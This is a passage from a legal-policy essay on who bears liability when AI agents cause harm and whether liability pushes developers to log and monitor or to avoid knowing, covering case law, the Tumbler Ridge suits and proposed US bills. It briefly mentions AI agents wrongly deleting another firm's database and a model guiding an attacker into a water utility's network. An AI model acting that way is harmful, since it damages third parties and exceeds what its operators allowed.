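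A developer that is liable for its customers' accidents will prefer large customers that can reimburse it, which puts small deployers at a disadvantage. A law that requires deployers to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance has a similar effect. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements can make people more careful but may also exclude some whose activity is worth the risk. A two-person company with an excellent coding agent could be excluded.

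One solution is to collect the expected loss in advance. At the earlier rate of one wrongful deletion in 100,000 jobs, the small firm could easily pay 50 cents per job. Shavell made the same argument in a 2005 survey for taxes on dangerous activities, which a business with few assets can afford even when it could not cover the damages. The developer or the deployer could add the 50 cents to the bill and use it to buy insurance for outsiders. If every firm paid the same amount, a careless firm would save nothing by improving, so the charge would have to be lower for firms whose agents cannot reach other companies' databases.

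## Does liability encourage developers to monitor and log, or to avoid knowing?

In the economic examples so far, victims can prove who harmed them. When an AI agent causes the harm, the proof is usually a log, and the businesses a victim might sue decide whether to keep one.

A developer that monitors its customers can stop some harmful acts, which reduces the damages it might owe. But it also learns about acts it fails to stop, creates a record that victims can use in court, and looks more in control. Jennifer Arlen, a legal scholar, described the same conflict for corporate crime in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that polices its staff deters some crimes but uncovers others for which it can be fined. If those extra fines exceed what the company saves by preventing crimes, heavier penalties may lead it to police its staff less.

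### When it is cheaper to keep no logs

Suppose a developer is strictly liable for any harm that victims can prove its model caused. In this invented example, if the developer keeps no logs, its customers' agents cause $5 million of harm a year and victims can prove 20 percent of it, so the developer pays $1 million. Keeping logs costs $0.2 million a year and helps the developer catch problems early, which reduces the harm to $3 million. But victims can now prove 80 percent of that harm, so the developer pays $2.4 million in damages, or $2.6 million including the logs. It therefore saves $1.6 million a year by keeping no logs, although logs would reduce the combined cost of harm and logging from $5 million to $3.2 million.

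Higher damages strengthen the developer's incentive not to keep logs. If courts doubled every award, the developer would pay 2.0 without logs and 5.0 with them, so it would save 3.0 by keeping none.

A court can reverse this choice by presuming that the developer's model caused the harm whenever logs are missing. The developer then faces a cost of 5.0 without logs and 2.6 with them, so it keeps logs. A partial presumption is enough if it lets victims recover more than 52 percent of their losses when logs are missing, because logging is then cheaper.

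The choice also depends on what the legal test requires. The table assumes that, under the knowledge rule, the developer's reviewers had seen warnings about a third of the remaining harm and that, under the fault rule, a court would regard logging as part of reasonable care.

| What liability depends on | Developer pays without logs | Developer pays with logs | Does it log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control nor knowledge nor fault | 1.0 | 2.6 | No |
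| Control, if monitoring creates it | 0 | 2.6 | No |
| Control, if the power to monitor is enough | 1.0 | 2.6 | No |
| Knowledge | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| Fault | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Neither, with causation presumed if logs are missing | 5.0 | 2.6 | Yes |

Strict liability ignores control and knowledge, but it still discourages logging because the victim has to prove causation and logs could supply the proof. The control test discourages monitoring more if monitoring gives a developer control. The Ninth Circuit avoided that result in *Napster* by treating a reserved right to police users as evidence of control, so a company that had the right gained nothing by not using it. A company can still gain by designing its service so that it can't police users, as the file-sharing companies in *Grokster* did. The Supreme Court counted their failure to develop filters as evidence that they intended people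 to infringe, but added that this failure would not be enough for liability on its own.

The fault rule encourages logging only if courts expect developers to keep logs. Otherwise, a careful developer owes nothing whether or not it keeps them, and it saves the 0.2 cost of logging if it doesn't.

Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated the company as knowing about the patent, holding that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids learning it. A developer that refused to look into one customer's alarming requests might meet this test, but one that kept no records of anyone probably would not, because it would suspect nothing about any particular customer.

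Developers also have reasons to log besides liability, such as fixing faults and catching attackers. If those benefits were worth more than 1.6 in the example, the developer would keep logs under strict liability too. OpenAI keeps abuse logs for 30 days by default, which suggests that such benefits are substantial.

### Testing for risks

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. A company that tests its product thoroughly can use the tests as evidence of care, but the same tests may help a victim prove causation. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators in those industries can demand tests.

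Strict liability solves only part of this problem. A victim no longer has to prove carelessness, but evidence that a model causes harm becomes more expensive for the developer, and evidence of recklessness can still increase the award. Ramakrishnan also points out that causation rules can favor riskier ways of releasing a model. Victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to show which model the attacker used if he downloaded the weights than if he used an API that logs requests. Strict liability doesn't make the developer weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will consider the open release careless, as a negligence rule does.

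Courts do not always accept ignorance as an excuse. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit held asbestos makers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and to a duty to test their products, although they had never studied how those products affected workers. By that standard, a developer of coding agents could not defend itself by showing that it never checked whether its model deleted the wrong data.

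A victim would still have to show that the missing test would have prevented the injury. Weil considers this a serious obstacle and a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after a doctor at a naval hospital prescribed double the maximum recommended dose of a drug. The Second Circuit held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of injury more likely, and that injury follows, a court may infer that the act caused it.

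These doctrines protect victims who know what harmed them. They do less to make a company look for unnoticed dangers, since nobody sues over those. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures add extra damages when a developer that injures someone failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or failed to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the company's officers and directors could be personally liable for such failures. But he doubts that liability rules alone can correct the incentive to avoid looking, and favours regulators who can check developers' risk research before anyone is hurt.

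Company law could also push directors to find out more. In *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, Arlen (2023) proposes deterring corporate crime through directors' duties to acquire information, because weak enforcement and conflicts between managers' interests and the company's undermine criminal fines.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

American judges created a penalty for monitoring in the 1990s, in two defamation cases. *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned Rumorville, a newsletter carried on a forum of the early online service CompuServe. Another company managed the forum, and CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it appeared. The federal judge compared CompuServe to a library or a bookshop, which is liable for defamation only if it knows or has reason to know what a publication contains. CompuServe won because it neither knew nor had reason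 to know what the newsletter said.

Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a family service. It published rules on content, used software to screen for offensive words and appointed "board leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994, an anonymous user of one of Prodigy's message boards accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher, responsible for the message as a newspaper is for a reader's letter. He reasoned that Prodigy had chosen to exercise editorial control and had to accept the greater liability that came with it.

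A service could therefore reduce its liability by reading nothing. Congress responded within nine months with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under this section, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what someone else posts, and it is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. The Fourth Circuit extended the protection in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) to services that had received complaints about a message. It reasoned that liability based on notice would push services to delete whatever people complained about and discourage them from monitoring.

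The two rulings are good evidence that a badly designed test can penalize monitoring. They are weaker evidence about how companies behave, because Congress changed the law before anyone could observe whether services had stopped moderating. Section 230 probably would not protect the developer in the database case. It covers information that somebody else provides, and the developer's own model wrote the delete command.

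### Takedowns and the 2018 sex-trafficking law

Congress did not extend section 230 to copyright. A host must remove material promptly after a valid notice to keep its protection under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but it does not have to monitor for infringement. The main danger of this rule is that hosts remove too much.

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample of more than 1,800 removal requests, drawn from about 108 million sent over six months, mostly to Google's web search. In 4.2 percent, the targeted page did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which implies about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. Another 28.4 percent raised clear questions about their validity. The sample does not show how often hosts comply with doubtful requests.

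Small experiments have tested how internet companies respond to takedown complaints. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted an out-of-copyright text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli with ten internet providers, then complained from a free email account in the name of an invented society. Seven providers removed the text. In a 2011 test in India by Rishabh Dara, six of seven online companies removed more than the flawed notices justified. Seventeen companies are too few to give a reliable rate, but the results fit the theory that hosts remove too much when a complaint can make them liable. Removing a page takes a host little effort, while keeping it risks a lawsuit. A developer that became liable after a complaint about a customer's agent would have a similar reason to close the account without investigating, and the complaint might come from the customer's competitor.

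The 2018 law usually called FOSTA removed part of section 230's protection for websites involved in sex trafficking and created a federal crime of running a website with intent to promote prostitution. Two days after the Senate passed the bill, Craigslist closed its personal advertisements section instead of trying to monitor it more closely, explaining that it could not take the risk without jeopardizing its other services.

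The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new crime only once in almost three years. It also found that the market had broken up and partly moved to websites hosted abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online for *Erased* (2020). Seventy-two percent reported less stable incomes, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents volunteered, so these proportions may not hold for sex workers in general.

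The FBI seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, five days before FOSTA took effect, which makes the law's effects difficult to isolate. Prosecutors probably caused much of the disruption without the law. Craigslist's decision is clearer evidence, since the company gave the law as its reason.

### Tumbler Ridge

The most important current test of whether monitoring exposes an AI developer to liability involves a chatbot, not an agent. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

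O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that staff had then reviewed it. They banned it for breaking the company's rules but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

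The plaintiffs allege that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled the team (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). OpenAI denies that its policy chief, whom the plaintiffs blame, took part in the decision. By September, the company and its chief executive faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia then filed its own suit (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).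 No court has decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

Much of the plaintiffs' case depends on OpenAI having scanned the account. If it hadn't, they could not allege that it knew of the danger and chose not to act. They would have to argue instead that it should have been monitoring the account, or that ChatGPT's replies were themselves harmful.

OpenAI nevertheless promised to monitor more. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under its new criteria. She also promised better detection of banned users who return and regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger its automated systems. She wrote before most of the suits were filed and under pressure from Canadian ministers, so her letter is better evidence of the effect of publicity than of liability.

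Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, considers whether AI companies should have a duty like the one California's highest court imposed on psychotherapists in 1976, after a patient told his therapist he intended to kill a woman and later killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. Lior counts 29 American states that now impose such a duty and 17 that only allow therapists to warn.

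She supports a narrow version of the duty for AI companies, limited to conversations that automated systems flag. She warns that a broad duty could lead companies to stop monitoring to avoid knowing anything, although she expects courts to reject wilful blindness. Her version may not remove that incentive, since a company that built no flagging system would have no flagged conversations. She also describes a suit that Jonathan Gavalas's father brought against Google after his son died by suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. A duty triggered by flags would expose Google to liability, but not a competitor that monitored too little to flag the account.

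American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but it doesn't require them to look for it. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports and Meta made more than 30 million. The companies run very different services, so the law only partly explains the gap, but it clearly allows a service to do very little searching.

A duty to warn would also produce false alarms. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot, 100 of them are planning an attack, and the company wrongly reports only one innocent user in 100,000. The police would receive about 3,000 reports about people who had planned nothing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a system intended to limit such reports, in which trained staff assess what the software flags and notify the police only of imminent and credible threats. OpenAI gave a threshold of this kind as its reason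 for not calling the police in the Tumbler Ridge case.

### Logging duties and presumptions

Lawmakers can address the problem more directly by requiring logs. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and their providers and the businesses that deploy them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary coding, so these rules would not require the deployer in the deletion case to keep logs.

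Srinivasan proposes a wider duty for jobs in which agents from different companies pass work to one another. Every handoff would need a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. Without these records, she argues, a victim could not show which agent caused the harm, and a court would have no evidence for dividing the fault. In the case of the deleted database, each business could likewise blame the others if there were no log. A log might show that the firm supplied the token, that the deployer's program did not ask anyone for approval, and that the model had received a warning about who owned the server.

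Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In technically complex cases, if a claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or causal link, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

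The penalty for refusing to disclose gives a company no clear reason to create logs, because a company without logs has nothing to withhold. A separate logging duty would make the rule much stronger if courts treated that duty as a safety requirement.

American courts have even less power over missing records. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party destroyed it to keep it from an opponent. The rule applies once a company should expect a lawsuit, so a developer that deleted its copy on its normal schedule before the outside company complained did not violate it.

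State tort law offers a better model. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool while nobody was watching. California law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign warning that there was none, and the motel had done neither. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. If a statute required logs for agents that can delete data, a court could shift the burden of proof in the same way to a deployer that kept none.

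Such a presumption should apply only to a business that could have kept the record. The deployer in the deletion case could easily have done so, because its own program ran the command. Applying the presumption to a company that releases open weights, and so can't record how others use its model, would amount to strict liability for everything people do with it.

### Rewards for looking

The law can reduce liability for companies that keep logs instead of penalizing those that don't. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compared strict corporate liability with rules that mitigate it for companies that run compliance programmes or report their own wrongdoing. They concluded that a mixture works best in most settings, with a high penalty by default and a lower one for companies that have met their duties to monitor and report.

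US criminal law has moved in this direction since the 1991 sentencing guidelines for organizations, as *Organizational Misconduct* explains. An effective compliance programme can take three points off a company's culpability score. If the base fine is $10 million, a reduction from five points to two lowers the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. Ohio applied a similar idea to tort claims in 2018 by giving businesses a defence to some data-breach suits if they follow a recognized security framework.

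In the logging example, a safe harbour (a rule that protects companies that meet stated conditions) would have to cut the damages of a developer with logs by more than two-thirds, from 2.4 to below 0.8, for the developer to choose to log. Victims would still be better off than without logs, bearing about 2.2 of the harm themselves instead of 4.0. A presumption of causation would leave them bearing only 0.6, but it would cost the developer more.

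The weakness of a safe harbour for monitoring and logging is that companies can satisfy it on paper. Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that internal compliance programmes may do little to prevent wrongdoing and serve largely as window dressing. A developer could keep logs that nobody reads, or repeatedly flag an account without acting. A safe harbour should depend on how the company responded to its warnings.

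### The privacy cost of logs

Logs can hold medical questions, trade secrets and passwords as well as evidence. The *New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and applied to most consumer accounts and to ordinary API customers. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

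OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

The preservation order did not cover customers with zero data retention. A business worried that its requests could appear in someone else's lawsuit therefore had a new reason to choose zero retention, which leaves less evidence.

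A judge can also make logs public. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's conversations sealed. She ordered their release on December 8, apart from narrow redactions and the passages on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited a federal law restricting the disclosure of electronic communications, but she found it had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT.

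If the developer's customers run a million jobs a year, the $1.8 million that logs save in the example comes to $1.80 per job. Logs are not worth keeping if the lost privacy and risk of leaks harm users by more than that. The harm per job is likely to be small for a coding agent and much larger for a chatbot that people consult about their marriages.

Much of the useful evidence about an agent's actions contains little private conversation. For the deleted database, a court mainly needs the command, the time, whose credential the program used, and whether anyone approved the deletion. The deployer could keep those four items for a year and delete the conversation after 30 days, though the remaining record would not show whether a badly worded instruction had caused the mistake.

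## Which allocations have lawmakers proposed?

Under current American law, the firm and the deployer would probably share the $50,000 loss, and the outside company would collect between $25,000 and $45,000, depending on the state. Members of Congress have proposed several changes to this, none of which is law, and the White House has made its own recommendations. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, published two model bills for legislators to copy, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* and *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*.

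The table uses the facts of the earlier example, in which the firm and the deployer were careless but the model's developer was not. "Unchanged" means the loss stays where it falls under current law.

| Proposal | Form | Who pays for the deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | The developer |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Template, July 2026 | Unchanged, because the loss is too small |
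| Model bill on product liability | Template, July 2026 | Unchanged, unless the model was defective |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Mostly the deployer |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Mostly the deployer |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate proposal, October 2026 | Probably unchanged |
| RISE Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Unchanged, because programmers rarely need a licence |
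| White House framework | Recommendations to Congress, March 2026 | Unchanged, unless the firm misused the agent |

### Developers pay even if they were careful

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Its testing and warnings would therefore not protect it, and the outside company would have a defendant that can pay the whole $50,000.

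Holding developers liable without fault gives them a strong reason to add safeguards. The effect on users depends on whether the developer can recover the money from a firm that used the agent carelessly, and whether that firm can pay. Liability without fault does not by itself encourage monitoring, but it would if courts also presumed causation when logs were missing.

The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm also imposes strict liability, but only for disasters. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The harm must involve at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over 12 months. The bill exempts deployers and users.

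One deleted database is far below this threshold, but the 12-month rule adds separate losses together. If lost data counts as property damage, 20,000 deletions at $50,000 each would reach $1 billion. That would take two billion jobs a year at the earlier rate of one wrongful deletion per 100,000 jobs. A developer whose model deleted 19,999 databases would owe nothing under this bill, but could become liable for all of them after one more deletion. The bill gives developers a reason to prevent one flaw from spreading widely, but little reason to reduce small, scattered losses.

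For five years, a developer that releases open weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions of its model. This is much narrower than strict liability for everything people do with a model, but it would still discourage the release of models that could help someone build a biological weapon, which seems to be the intention.

Victims of a catastrophe would still have to show whose model caused it, so a developer would have some reason to keep fewer logs. That incentive is probably weaker than it is for a deleted database, because governments would investigate a catastrophe thoroughly and could find other evidence.

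The institute's second bill would treat the same large models as products under each state's existing law. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The outside company would no longer have to argue about whether an API is a service. It would still have to prove a defect, which is difficult when the developer has tested the model and its mistakes are rare.

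If a jury did find a defect, the developer would be much worse off, because the bill allows joint and several liability. Suppose the jury assigned 50 percent of the loss to the firm, 40 percent to the deployer and 10 percent to the developer. The outside company could collect all $50,000 from the developer, which could then recover $20,000 from the deployer and $5,000 from the firm. The developer would bear $25,000, five times its share. The factors the bill gives courts for judging whether a model is defective include human control mechanisms and safety protocols, so monitoring could count in a developer's favour, as it does under a fault rule.

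Both bills void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to its customers. The Future of Life Institute argues that smaller businesses sign these contracts even though they can do little to test or fix the model. The ban has a sound basis, because such contracts can undo a strict liability rule when users are able to pay. The institute also argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden for victims, because the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. "Impossible" is too strong, since OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face breach, but victims cannot count on a developer to do so.

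### Dividing the loss between makers and users

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so defendants could no longer argue that a stranger cannot recover for purely financial loss.

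The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. The company that built the coding agent would therefore be a developer too, and its failure to require approval for unusual deletions could be a design defect. The bill treats unexpected behaviours as part of a product's design, so the company could not defend itself by arguing that it never intended the deletion. The outside company could also sue the model's developer, but it would have to show that the model was defective or the warnings inadequate.

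The firm would be a "deployer", the bill's word for anyone who uses or operates an AI system. Deployers are liable only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it, and leaving a token in a file is neither. If the outside company sued everyone involved, the court would have to dismiss the firm as long as the developer was a party, subject to the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. The outside company could perhaps still sue the firm for negligence under state law, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. If that claim failed, the careless firm would pay nothing and would have little reason to check its agent's work.

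The user can be liable in the developer's place if a court cannot reach the developer or the developer is insolvent. The firm would then be liable for the agent's defects, although it could pay only $5,000. The rule would matter most to businesses that download models from developers abroad. A foreign developer would also have to name someone in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering its system there.

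Two parts of the bill need redrafting. The section on developers' liability is headed "harm to business or consumer", but the bill lets only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals sue. The outside company might therefore be unable to bring a claim, even though the bill was apparently written partly for businesses. The bill also makes parties who share responsibility jointly and severally liable only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Suppose the firm had altered the agent and owed 60 percent of the loss, and the deployer owed 40 percent. Under true joint and several liability, the outside company would collect its full $50,000, including $45,000 from the deployer. If each party owes only its own portion, the company collects $25,000.

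The bill does little to reward monitoring, because courts would judge a product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it. It does make missing logs less useful to a defendant, because a court could infer a defect from the accident itself if that kind of accident ordinarily results from defects.

The bill would also void contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A court would have to decide whether the $12,000 cap in the earlier example was unreasonable. The bill does not mention indemnities from customers, so developers could still try to shift their losses that way.

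Durbin argues in the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the AI LEAD Act will force companies to design for safety by allowing victims to sue. A one-page case for the bill from the Senate Judiciary Committee adds that the bill does not tell companies which precautions to take. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the AI company Bria AI have endorsed it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the official summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

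Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft released on March 18, 2026, would divide the loss in nearly the same way as the AI LEAD Act. Its rules on developers, modification, misuse and contract waivers closely resemble that bill's, as described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would also repeal section 230, which probably does not cover the deletion anyway.

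Blackburn's draft does more than the AI LEAD Act to make companies look for problems. Developers of advanced AI could be fined at least $1 million a day for refusing to join federal evaluations, so they could no longer avoid damaging evidence by not testing. The draft also requires yearly audits of high-risk systems, but the audits cover bias and political discrimination rather than dangerous actions.

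### Liability for hacking

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, would change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that they had, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse), published a day later, described only an announcement of plans.

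According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill sets different standards for operators and developers. An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both face civil and criminal penalties, and Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences.

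The small firm was careless, but it did not know its agent would enter another company's server, so it would probably not be liable. The developer should have known that a strong coding model can hack, since developers test for that ability. The case against the developer would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and in the example they were. The outside company would have to rely on state negligence law.

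The bill would close most of the gap that current law leaves by requiring intent. If the Hugging Face breach happened again, a court could find the safeguards inadequate, given the disabled filters and the early warnings, without deciding whether anyone intended the attack.

The bill has a mixed effect on monitoring. An operator's liability depends on knowledge, so an operator that does not watch its agents has a better defence. A developer cannot rely on ignorance in the same way, and a court might treat monitoring as one of the reasonable safeguards. But the threat of prison could make staff reluctant to write down what they find, a version of the problem Arlen described in corporate crime.

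### Protecting developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act in 2025. It would protect developers from some claims when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use their systems at work. PYMNTS reported that developers would qualify only if they published a model card (a document describing a model and its limits) and key design specifications. NBC News reported that the protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

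If a licensed engineer relies on an AI tool's calculation and the mistake costs a client $50,000, under Lummis's proposal the engineer would pay and could not pass the claim to a developer that met its conditions. Lummis argues that professionals are ultimately responsible for their own advice and can choose their tools more wisely if developers disclose more. This is reasonable when the professional can check the answer, but less so when an agent acts overnight and nobody exercises professional judgment over each step.

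The RISE Act rewards developers for disclosure, not for monitoring their customers. A developer that monitored its customers and kept finding the same dangerous mistake might even lose its protection, because continuing to sell the tool unchanged could count as recklessness.

The White House recommended broader protection for developers in its National Policy Framework of March 20, 2026. According to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*, the framework recommends that developers not be held responsible for third parties' misuse of their tools and that Congress avoid open-ended liability rules that could produce excessive lawsuits. Supporters of limited liability argue that holding developers responsible for every use would make it too costly to build AI in the United States and could push development to countries with weaker rules.

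The shield for misuse has little bearing on the deletion, because nobody tried to cause it. The developer might argue that leaving a powerful token within the agent's reach was misuse, but that would count ordinary carelessness as misuse. The shield applies more clearly to a case mentioned at the Senate hearing on September 30. An AI model had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network, where the attack involved more than 2,800 attempts to use credentials. Under the framework, a developer would owe the utility nothing, even if it could have spotted the attack. Liability would give the developer no reason to look for such attacks, although it might still do so to protect its reputation.

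Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to take a different position in September, when he told the House Financial Services Committee that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later he said the government could not absolve AI companies of responsibility (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

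The two positions are compatible if developers are liable for their own failures but not for their customers' crimes. However, Bessent promised more than current law provides. Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Under that law, the careful developer in the deletion case would probably owe nothing. The creator most likely to pay is the company that built the agent, which may be a small business using someone else's model.

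On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm. A company that complies gives victims evidence against it, and a White House warning does not protect it from their claims.

### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

Hawley chaired the September 30 hearing on attacks by AI agents. He compared agents to other products and argued that if a recklessly made one shuts down a bank or a hospital, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). His argument is about deterrence as much as fairness. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties expected liability for makers and users to give companies more incentive to prevent attacks.

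Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel were more concerned about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that the country had to keep innovating to avoid falling behind, and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar point. This argument doesn't settle which party should pay for a particular accident. If agents cause $50,000 of damage, someone bears that loss under any rule, and protecting the developer leaves it with the victim or the developer's customers. The China argument is stronger against rules that would keep useful products off the market, such as unlimited strict liability for open weights.

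Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought state tort law was flexible enough to cover many of these cases. He also pointed to the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices. But he warned that the intent requirement in criminal law was written with humans in mind. According to LaCasse, Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for both when such an attack causes death or serious physical injury.

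Ohm's strict liability proposal would not help the outside company, which lost only data. It would help a patient injured when an agent disabled a hospital's computers, who could not have checked the agent or bargained with anyone who had. Because the proposal covers only physical injury, it also would not apply to everyday business mistakes, where several companies may have been able to take precautions. Of the strict liability proposals, this one has the clearest rationale. It would still need a rule on missing logs, since the injured patient has to identify the model.

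Two other witnesses made proposals that deal directly with records. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wanted developers to preserve agents' written reasoning in a form people can read. He also wanted independent researchers to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, called for developers to disclose their incident logs to outsiders. A July 2026 House bill, as described by the Office of Rep. Lieu, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records. Any of these proposals could make it easier for a court to decide who pays the $50,000, though none of them settles that question.

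Senators have also discussed a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that the commerce secretary might be able to ask for proof of those steps. This would give developers a reason to test and keep records before anyone was hurt. The outside company would not benefit directly, because its loss is not a catastrophe and the proof would go to the government.

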